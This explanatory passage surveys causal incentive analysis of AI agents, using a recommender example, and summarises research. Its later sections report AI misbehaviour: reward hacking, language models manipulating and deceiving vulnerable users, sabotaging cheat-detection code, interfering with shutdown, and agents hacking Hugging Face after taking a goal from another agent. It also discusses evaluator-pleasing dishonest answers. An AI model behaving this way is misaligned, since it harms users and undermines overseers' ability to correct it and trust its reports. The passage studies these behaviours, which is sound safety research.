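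One example is a consumer who divides money between two periods. The consumer cannot spend more than they have, and whatever they save earns interest and can be spent in the second period. Savings are the only link between the periods. The best choice in the second period is to spend everything, so the analyst can solve that period first, work out what each amount of savings is worth, and then use those values to solve the first period.

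Benthall and Lujan's *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time and lets the weight on future rewards vary. It can also represent how an agent forms its memories, including the resources that remembering uses. The usual model of an agent with partial information, a partially observable Markov decision process, instead assumes that the agent draws rational conclusions from everything it has seen. Their model so far covers only one agent. It makes large diagrams easier to assemble and solve, but the modeller must still establish which arrows are correct.

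### Several decisions and imperfect memory

The simplest way to handle several decisions is to treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. This works for many questions, but it hides what the agent would gain from observing something at a particular step. Another way is to fix the policy for every decision but one and analyse the remaining decision.

Analysing one decision while holding the others fixed can give the wrong answer. Suppose a recommender sees a profile that is right for 80% of users and writes a one-letter note, A or B. Later it reads the note, without seeing the profile, and chooses a sport or music post. As before, a matching post brings 0.6 clicks and a mismatched post 0.2. The table gives the expected clicks.

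| Rule for writing the note | Reads A as sport, B as music | Reads A as music, B as sport | Ignores the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for sport, B for music | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| A for music, B for sport | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Always A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the recommender will ignore the note, the profile is worth nothing when it writes the note, and if it always writes A, it has no reason to read the note. Always writing A and ignoring the note are therefore best responses to each other, but together they bring only 0.40 clicks. A recommender that chooses both rules together gets 0.52 clicks, so the profile is worth 0.12 clicks.

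In the loan experiment in the previous section, ordinary training likewise found a code that the summary and the later decision shared.

The difficulty is that the best way to read the note depends on the rule for writing it, and the best way to write it depends on the rule for reading it. A problem has *sufficient recall*, or is *soluble*, if the decisions can be put in an order such that the agent can choose the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed earlier. To test this, one adds a node Π to each decision to stand for its rule. For every decision D_i, the rules of the earlier decisions must then satisfy

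Π_{<i} ⊥ U(D_i) | Pa(D_i) ∪ {D_i},

where U(D_i) contains the utilities downstream of D_i and Pa(D_i) is what the agent observes. The recommender fails this test. It would pass if it could see the profile again when choosing the post, because the meaning of the note would no longer matter.

An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always has sufficient recall, but an agent with less memory can have it too. For example, if the current state contains everything that matters for the future, an agent that sees that state doesn't need to remember how it got there.

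For problems with sufficient recall, van Merwijk and colleagues proved that a test from around 2000 is complete for value of information. The analyst removes nonrequisite information links one at a time, retesting the rest after each removal, until no nonrequisite links are left. A variable can have positive value for a decision if and only if its link to that decision remains. The order of removal doesn't affect the result.

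The test should be repeated because removing one link can make another fail. Suppose the recommender sees both the note and the profile when it chooses the post. At first, the link from the profile to the note-writing decision passes the test, because the note might affect clicks. But the note adds no information beyond the profile, so the link from the note to the choice of post is removed. The note then has no route to clicks, so the link from the profile to the note-writing decision now fails the test and is removed too.

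Proving completeness is harder with several decisions. In the single-decision proof, the analyst chooses functions that carry a hidden value along a path. If the path runs through another decision, the analyst cannot choose that decision's rule, because the agent chooses it. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore construct further paths that give the agent a reason to pass the value on. Those paths may run through more decisions, so the construction branches like a tree.

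The theorem does not cover memories of the agent's own decisions. Suppose an agent makes two choices that both affect its utility, and sees the first before making the second. The test marks the link between them as requisite, even though the agent can fix its first choice in advance and so does not need to observe it.

Less is known about agents without sufficient recall. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey et al., 2024) shows that some conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but does not establish this for the whole test.

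### When information hurts the agent that has it

A single agent never loses by observing more, because it can ignore what it sees, but when there are other agents, observing more can leave it worse off because of how they react.

Suppose a buyer's program can offer €5,000 for a used car, and another program decides whether to sell. The car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth €8,000 to the seller and €10,000 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to the seller and €2,000 to the buyer. The buyer never knows the quality.

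If the seller's program can't observe the quality either, it values the car at €4,000 on average and accepts the €5,000 offer. The buyer gets a car worth €6,000 on average, so the offer is worth making. If the seller's program can observe the quality, it keeps good cars and sells only bad ones. A buyer who knows this makes no offer, because it would mean paying €5,000 for a car worth €2,000.

| What the seller's program sees | Offer made? | Seller's average, including any unsold car | Buyer's average gain |
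|---|---|---|---|
| Not the quality | Yes | €5,000 | €1,000 |
| The quality, and the buyer knows this | No | €4,000 | €0 |
| The quality, but the buyer does not know this | Yes | €6,500 | −€1,500 |

The seller loses €1,000 because the buyer knows it has the information. It could promise to ignore what it sees, but the buyer would have no reason to believe the promise, because once the offer arrives, the seller does better by keeping a good car.

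*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal framework for settings with several agents. In a *causal game*, every decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so analysts usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

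Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions that happen before the agents choose their policies from those that happen afterwards. Agents can adapt to the first kind but not to the second. If the seller's program is given access to the quality before either side chooses a policy, and both sides know this, the result is the second row of the table. The third row requires an intervention that only the seller can adapt to. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to such cases. It also represents commitment, in which an agent gains by binding itself to a policy before the game starts. If the seller's program could bind itself to accept every offer, and the buyer could verify this, the seller would get €5,000 again.

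### Nodes for the policies themselves

The buyer moves first, so an ordinary diagram of the game has no arrow from the seller's decision to the buyer's. But whether the buyer makes an offer depends on how the seller's program would respond. To show this, Hammond and colleagues add a *mechanism node* for every variable. For a decision, this node represents the rule the agent follows. For any other variable, it represents the probabilities of the variable's values. An arrow from one mechanism node to a decision's mechanism node means that the agent's rule depends on the rule or probabilities the first node represents.

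A graphical test shows which mechanisms can matter to a decision D. For any other variable V, one adds an extra parent V̂ to V. The mechanism of V can matter to the rule for D if

V̂ ⊥̸ U(D) | Pa(D) ∪ {D},

where U(D) now contains only the utilities that belong to the agent making the decision and lie downstream of it. In the car game, the seller's rule matters to the buyer, because it affects what the buyer gets and the buyer sees nothing that would block the path. The buyer's rule doesn't matter to the seller, who already sees whether there is an offer. We can therefore work out the seller's rule first and then the buyer's, as we did above.

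### The actor and the critic

Mechanism nodes also help with a puzzle about a common design in reinforcement learning. In an *actor-critic* system, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor picks an action on the critic's advice. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. In the model in *Discovering Agents*, the actor's utility is the critic's score for the action it takes, and the critic's utility is

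−(actual reward − predicted reward)².

The actor's utility depends only on the critic's scores and its own choice. No path leads from the action through the state to that utility, so the single-agent criterion finds no control incentive on the state. In 2019 Paul Christiano raised a similar problem with a diagram that treated only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, yet the system as a whole steers the state towards high reward.

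Suppose the recommender has a critic, which learns from experience that calm posts bring 0.40 clicks and provocative posts 0.70, and an actor, which therefore shows provocative posts. If users became immune to polarisation, the critic would learn that provocative posts now bring only 0.35, and the actor would switch to calm posts. The actor's behaviour thus depends on how posts change opinions, although its own utility does not include opinions.

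In the graph with mechanism nodes, the state's mechanism affects the critic's rule, which affects the actor's rule. There is no direct arrow from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule, because the actor would not change its behaviour if the critic kept its old scores. In a coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as a single agent maximising reward, the ordinary criterion finds the incentive on the state. The paper leaves open how to define a control incentive for several agents that captures their joint influence.

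The same method exposes an ambiguity in the diagram of the recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks. The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not the click model's training data include the effects of changed opinions. Adding mechanism nodes shows the difference between the two designs. If the data include those effects, an arrow runs from the way opinions change to the way the system calculates predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the recommender's policy. For example, if posts no longer polarised people, a newly trained model would predict fewer clicks for provocative posts and the recommender would stop showing them. If the data exclude those effects, the first arrow is missing.

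*Discovering Agents* concludes that one can trust the graphical criteria only when no mechanism other than an agent's decision rule depends on another mechanism. This condition often holds for physical processes but often fails when one part of a system learns from data about another, as the click model does.

### Testing whether something is an agent

Someone has to decide which parts of each of these diagrams are agents. *Discovering Agents* proposes an experimental test, based on the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as an agent could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

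The procedure starts from a chosen set of variables, each with its mechanism node:

1. Take each pair of nodes, hold all the others fixed, and vary one of the pair. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, stop W from affecting anything else. Check whether V's mechanism still adapts to changes in W's. If so, W matters for its own sake and not just as a means.
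3. Stop V from affecting anything. If V's mechanism no longer adapts, it was adapting because of V's consequences.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so it learns to try going right.

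If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time, the mouse gets the cheese only 30% of the time when it tries to go right. Given enough trials, it learns to try left. It also switches if the cheese is usually on the left. The mouse's decision rule therefore depends on both the ice and the cheese.

The experimenter then makes the cheese equally easy to get from either side, so the mouse's position no longer matters. The mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. It does adapt to changes in the cheese's location, even though finding the cheese affects nothing else in the model. If its choice has no effect on its position, it adapts to nothing. The procedure therefore labels the choice of direction a decision and finding the cheese a utility.

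The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If we leave clicks out of our model of the recommender but keep posts and opinion, the recommender still adapts to changes in how posts affect opinion, and no variable in the model is downstream of opinion. The procedure then labels opinion as the recommender's utility, even though influencing opinion is only a means of getting clicks. If we leave out opinion instead, the model hides the recommender's incentive to influence it.

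The guarantee that the procedure recovers the right diagram also depends on strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every intervention, and the experimenter must be able to replace the mechanism of any variable with any function. This is more realistic in a software simulation than on a platform with real users. The procedure also fails when a human and a robot share the same utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because it treats them as one agent.

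Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether we include the process that created it. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so by this test it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its designers does count. Similarly, a recommender still in training would adapt if posts stopped polarising people, so the training process counts as an agent. Once training has ended, the recommender would generally go on showing provocative posts, so it usually does not count as one.

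## Do trained systems act on the incentives the graph shows?

Most definitions in the causal framework describe optimal policies, but training yields a policy that scored well in the situations it encountered, and many different policies can do that. A system may never find a rewarding behaviour that the graph allows, or it may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training. For example, a recommender may keep showing provocative posts because they brought clicks during training, even after the posts have stopped polarising anyone and showing them no longer maximises clicks.

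In that case, even the results that rule incentives out give less assurance about how the system will behave. A missing path guarantees that influence through a variable cannot raise the training objective, but the system may be pursuing something else. For example, the recommender rewarded for the clicks that a frozen model predicts has no control incentive on opinion. But its predicted clicks might have been high during training whenever people stayed on the platform for a long time, and it might have learned to keep people there. If polarised users stay longer, hardening users' opinions would then help the recommender pursue that learned goal, although the diagram of its reward has not changed.

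### Reward as a cause of learning

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner objected to treating a trained system as a maximiser of its reward. In common reinforcement learning algorithms, the reward is a number that sets how strongly an update reinforces the computations that led to recent actions. The system need not represent that number, let alone aim to increase it. Its goals depend on which computations were active when it received rewards. On this view, a utility node describes the reward that shaped the system, which may differ from what the system aims at.

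The objection matters most for reward tampering. Suppose the recommender could raise its score by editing the click log, but never did so in training. Training would then have reinforced picking certain posts for certain users, but never editing the log. A more capable version that later discovers that it can edit the log may have no reason to do so. If it plans ahead and aims to show engaging posts, it even has a reason not to edit the log, because rewards for editing would train it to pursue something else.

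Turner's argument is weaker for behaviour that occurs during training, so it applies mainly to opportunities that training never offered. A recommender that tries both kinds of post gets more reward for the provocative ones, so training makes it show them more often, whether or not anything inside the system represents clicks. Population-based training favoured cooperators in the same way, by copying whatever had scored well.

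Some systems also compute their expected reward explicitly. A program that searches through possible moves and scores each with a model of the reward is built to aim at that score. It is harder to tell whether language models aim at their reward. Their training data includes a great deal about training, tests and graders, so they can represent the process that scores them, but nothing in the training algorithm requires them to aim for a high score.

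### Goals that fit the training data equally well

A system that does pursue a goal may have learned the wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams to define this failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent acts optimally for the training objective in every training situation, but in new situations it acts optimally for some other objective and does very badly on the original one. This differs from ordinary incompetence because the agent is still competent at pursuing the other objective.

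Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran skilfully past it to the right-hand end. Shah, Varma and colleagues, also in 2022, trained an agent beside an expert partner that visited coloured spheres in the rewarded order. The agent learned to follow its partner, and it kept doing so when they replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, even though this lowered its reward. The reward was correct in both studies, so none of the redesigned objectives in the previous sections would have helped.

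The recommender can misgeneralise in the same way. During training, a recommender that pursues clicks and one that pursues polarised opinions both show provocative posts. Suppose polarised users later tire of the platform and click only 10% of the time.

| What the recommender pursues | Posts during training | Clicks during training | Posts after the change | Clicks after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
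| Clicks | Provocative | 0.70 | Calm | 0.40 |
| Polarised opinions | Provocative | 0.70 | Provocative | 0.10 |

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if both objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, and if the training procedure may return any agent that is optimal on the training data, then it may return one that misgeneralises. The proof takes an agent that is optimal for the unintended objective everywhere. This agent is also optimal for the intended objective on the training data, so the procedure may return it.

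The lemma is close to a restatement of its assumptions. It establishes only that a system may learn the unintended goal, and gives no probability. Real learning algorithms favour some solutions over others, and the lemma leaves open whether they tend to favour the intended goal. Designers can also reduce the ambiguity by adding situations in which the two goals call for different actions. Here, a few polarised users who had stopped clicking would have been enough, but the designers would have needed to think of including them.

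Incentive analysis can still be useful for a system with the wrong goal. The arrows between posts, opinions and clicks describe the world, so they stay the same. Only the utility node has to move, but nobody knows where in the graph to put it.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. In Levine's example, a drone wants only to deliver a pizza, but its map marks a motorway as the delivery point. The argument that an agent's incentives will come to oppose its principal's wishes also depends on beliefs, because it assumes that the agent can find the harmful policy. An agent that knows nothing about how posts affect opinions will find such a policy only by luck.

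Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that some agents must have such knowledge. An agent's *regret* is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best attainable. If an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of its utility. If its regret is small, its policies determine an approximation, which may miss weak arrows and whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

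The theorem rests on several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that affects its utility.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment.
- The agent copes with every mixture of *local interventions*, which fix a variable or transform its value without regard to the other variables, and it knows which mixture applies.
- The model is not a finely tuned exception. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of utility, and never its average, leaves no trace in optimal behaviour.

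The proof derives what the agent knows from the points at which its choice changes. Suppose a recommender chooses between sport and music posts without seeing anything about the user. A post that fits the user's current interest brings 0.6 clicks, and one that doesn't brings 0.2. A researcher wants to know the probability r that a user is interested in sport when there is a big match on television, but she can observe only the recommender's choices.

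She tells the recommender that one of two things will happen. With probability q, someone puts a match on television. Otherwise, someone sets the user's interest to music. The advantage of a sport post is 0.4 × (2r − 1) clicks in the first event and −0.4 in the second, so on average it is

q × 0.4 × (2r − 1) − (1 − q) × 0.4 = 0.4 × (2rq − 1).

An optimal recommender therefore switches from music to sport when q passes 1/(2r). If she raises q gradually and sees the switch at 0.625, she can work out that r = 0.8. She then repeats the procedure with the television showing no match. Because she set the television herself rather than just observing it, she can conclude that the match influences the interest if the two probabilities differ.

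A recommender with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If it never loses more than 0.02 clicks, the switch can fall between about 0.59 and 0.66, and her estimate of r can be between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt also ran an algorithm of this kind on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, to measure how errors in the recovered graph and probabilities depend on regret.

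The first condition excludes the recommender that polarises its users, because its posts affect clicks partly through opinions. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the condition mainly simplifies their proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan published a partial extension in 2025. The robustness requirement is harder to relax. Few real systems cope with every change to every variable in their surroundings, and an agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned less. Training across many environments also cannot teach an agent causal facts that its data do not reveal.

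Richens and Everitt suggest that their result answers a common complaint about causal methods in AI safety, that they need causal models nobody has. A sufficiently capable agent must contain such a model, and someone could extract it. This is of limited help to a platform, because the recommender's behaviour would reveal the figure missing from the logs, the 0.35 clicks that provocative posts bring from neutral users, only if the recommender could already adapt to changes that separate opinions from posts.

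### Agents that can reach many goals

A second theorem replaces changes in the environment with changes in the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that takes instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one". The number of steps in the instruction is its *depth*. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of them, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent follows a deterministic policy, and for every goal up to depth n it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

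√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof relies on offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent will show provocative posts ten times, always starting from the same state, and a click follows with probability 0.70 each time. The agent chooses between two goals, "at most k clicks" and "more than k clicks", and must reveal its choice by its first action. A perfect agent bets on more than k for every k up to 6 and switches at 7, because the median result is seven clicks. The switch shows that the probability of a click is between about 0.65 and 0.74. A hundred showings would narrow that range to between about 0.69 and 0.70.

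Longer goals can make up for an agent's poor performance. When P is 0.70, the model recovered from a perfect agent at depth 101 has an error of at most 0.065. The same bound holds at depth 1,001 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

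By contrast, a short-sighted agent that tries to reach a goal with its next action has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind puts no useful bound on any transition probability. This is mildly encouraging for short-sighted training such as MONA, because it does not force an agent to learn what it would need for a long plan. However, a language model may have already learned this from text before such training begins.

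The theorem guarantees less causal knowledge in an agent than the 2024 theorem does. If opinion and clicks change in the same time step, an agent can plan perfectly if it knows the probability of each combination, even if it doesn't know whether opinion drives clicks or only accompanies them. It would still show provocative posts and polarise its users. The two possibilities lead to different outcomes only when something changes opinion separately, which doesn't happen in a fixed environment. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

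Richens and colleagues restrict their proof to environments that the agent can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims the same conclusion without that restriction. Both theorems from the Richens group concern information that a policy contains. They do not establish that the agent consults a model when it plans. They also do not show what the agent wants, since each proof takes its goals as given.

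### Honest answers and predicted approval

Friedl and colleagues study whether training can produce an agent that honestly answers questions about things it knows and people do not. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. For agents that are optimal under every change in their environment, and whose observations settle the answer, an answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. The argument uses the 2024 theorem that such agents have an accurate picture of the world, which makes their best guesses correct.

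Rewarding true answers may not be enough to train an honest agent, because the evaluator who gives the reward can reward only what looks true. In the diagram, the agent's answer and the evaluator's verdict are the parents of utility, and the truth influences utility only through the verdict. An agent can therefore maximise its reward by predicting the verdict. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that does this an *evaluation simulator*.

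Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty, and an AI system earns a point each time its label matches hers. She overlooks one recognisable kind of fault, which occurs in 20 of the programs. An honest system that spots every fault earns 980 points, while a simulator, which predicts her labels, earns 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for this reward is a simulator. Rare, unpredictable slips do not have this effect, because the correct label is still the best prediction of hers.

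Suppose her labels are perfect throughout training. The honest system and the simulator both earn 1,000 points. After release, 50 in every 1,000 new programs contain faults too subtle for her to notice. The honest system reports these faults, but the simulator labels the programs correct. By the paper's impossibility theorem, training may produce the simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training procedure does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well. The proof applies the lemma on goal misgeneralisation, with "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" as the two objectives.

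The paper's theorem is weaker than its title suggests. It rules out only a guarantee that training will produce an honest system, and it applies only to procedures that do not favour one agent over another when both behave equally well in training. A learning algorithm might happen to favour honest systems, perhaps because honesty is simpler than modelling a particular engineer, though nobody has shown that it does. Developers could also base feedback on the system's internal workings, an approach Friedl and colleagues recommend studying further. Their model assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true of a very capable system.

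Economists have ways to make people reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. This works because the winner actually pays and receives the object. A language model in use gets no reward for each answer, so its honesty has to carry over from training. Friedl and colleagues note that their results cover both agents and systems that only answer questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed as a safer alternative to agents.

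### Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

One way to find out where the utility node belongs is to ask how well a candidate goal predicts what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. For each level of expected utility that is attainable, they take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. This gives a family of policies that range in competence and contain no structure beyond the pursuit of that utility. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a policy π towards a utility U is the advantage of the best predictor in the family over blind guessing:

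max over π′ of E_π[log π′(D | pa) − log(1/m)].

Here π′ ranges over the family, D is the decision, pa is what the agent observes, and m is the number of options. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms.

Suppose a recommender sees whether each user prefers sport or music. Half the users are in each group, and the click rates are the same as before. Each policy in the family matches the user's interest with some fixed probability. With logarithms to base 2, the measure gives the following results.

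| The recommender's policy | Expected clicks | Goal-directedness towards clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches the interest | 0.60 | 1 bit |
| Matches at random 80% of the time | 0.52 | 0.28 bits |
| Always shows sport | 0.40 | 0 bits |
| Never matches the interest | 0.20 | 1 bit |

The recommender that always shows sport is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero because assuming that it pursues clicks does not help to predict what it shows. The recommender that never matches scores as highly as the best one, because the family covers every attainable level of utility, including the lowest. A high score therefore means that clicks explain the behaviour, but it takes a separate check to tell whether the system seeks or avoids them.

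The score also depends on the situations in the test. If every user liked sport, always showing sport would score 1 bit, the same as deliberately matching each user's taste. This ambiguity also underlies goal misgeneralisation, and no formula applied to the same behaviour can remove it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a more sceptical position. The example partly supports that position, because an observer has to choose the utility function, the options and the test situations before calculating a score. Once those choices are fixed, however, the score does not depend on the observer's opinion.

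*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures goal-directedness as how much of its ability a language model uses when given a goal. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. They estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, then compared these estimates with its performance on the whole task. Most models did not fully use their abilities. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, was distinct from its raw performance, and changed only moderately when the prompt urged it to try harder.

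In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) got a similar result for encouragement. In an experiment with 240 runs, two models and 60 tasks with checkable answers, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the resources the system allotted to each task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 0.60 to 1.00, at 4.8 times the cost. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect of the prompts. It also tested incentives only as descriptions in a prompt, which differ from rewards that update the model. In the diagram, the prompt is something the agent observes, while the utility node represents what training optimised.

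These measures are relevant to the framework's first assumption, that an agent does whatever helps it reach its goal. Current evidence suggests that language models do so only partially. A model that doesn't fully pursue a goal its user has stated may not fully pursue an unstated one either, so it may not act on an incentive the graph shows. But the tests used goals given in prompts, so they don't show which goals training has instilled.

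### Language models trained on exploitable feedback

The experiments on path-specific objectives and MONA tested predictions from causal diagrams by removing a path from the objective and checking whether the behaviour changed. The studies that follow did not start from such diagrams. Their results fit diagrams drawn afterwards, which is weaker evidence because an analyst who can choose the diagram after seeing the results can usually find one that fits.

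In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The diagram for this setup has a path from the model's reply through the user's state of mind to the user's rating, like the recommender's path through opinion to clicks. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

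The other 98% of users serve as a comparison within the experiment. The same model, after the same training, mostly did not manipulate users when doing so would not raise its ratings. This is expected if the gain in ratings caused the manipulation, and it is hard to explain as a general decline in behaviour. The result also involves two incentives from the framework: the model gains from influencing vulnerable users because this raises its ratings, and it gains from knowing who is vulnerable because it can then manipulate some users without losing the approval of the rest. An average over all users would barely show the harm.

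Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and using another language model to filter out bad replies. Both remedies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The penalty for detected tampering in the block world failed in a similar way. The main limit of the Williams study is that its users were simulated. It shows that models learn to manipulate users when doing so raises their reward, but not how easily real people are manipulated, which determines how large the incentive is on a real platform.

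*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examines what happens after a model has learned to cheat. Anthropic's researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. A diagram easily accounts for this, because the reward depends on the tests and the model can influence the tests without solving the problem.

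The model also began to behave badly in situations outside its training. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Sabotage had never earned it any reward, so a diagram of the training process has no path that would explain it. The incentive analysis therefore predicts the cheating but not its most worrying consequence, the sabotage.

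In some of the study's training runs, the researchers told the model in advance that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost whenever it could, but misbehaviour outside the training tasks fell by 75 to 90%. The tasks and rewards were the same, so a diagram of actions and rewards would be the same for both sets of runs, even though the resulting models behaved very differently. This is good evidence for Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what the system was doing, and in what context, when it received it. The researchers had supplied the documents about cheating, so the experiment does not measure how often models start cheating without them.

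In tests, some language models have interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and how often they did so varied greatly with the wording of their instructions.

Behaviour outside a planned experiment is harder still to interpret. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This resembles value of information, since knowing how the scorer works helps an agent choose actions that score better, but nobody had predicted the break-in from a diagram. According to Levine, hundreds of the agents got the goal of hacking the site from another agent, not from any human. A diagram that showed only the objective developers had set for each agent would therefore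 have left out the immediate source of that goal.
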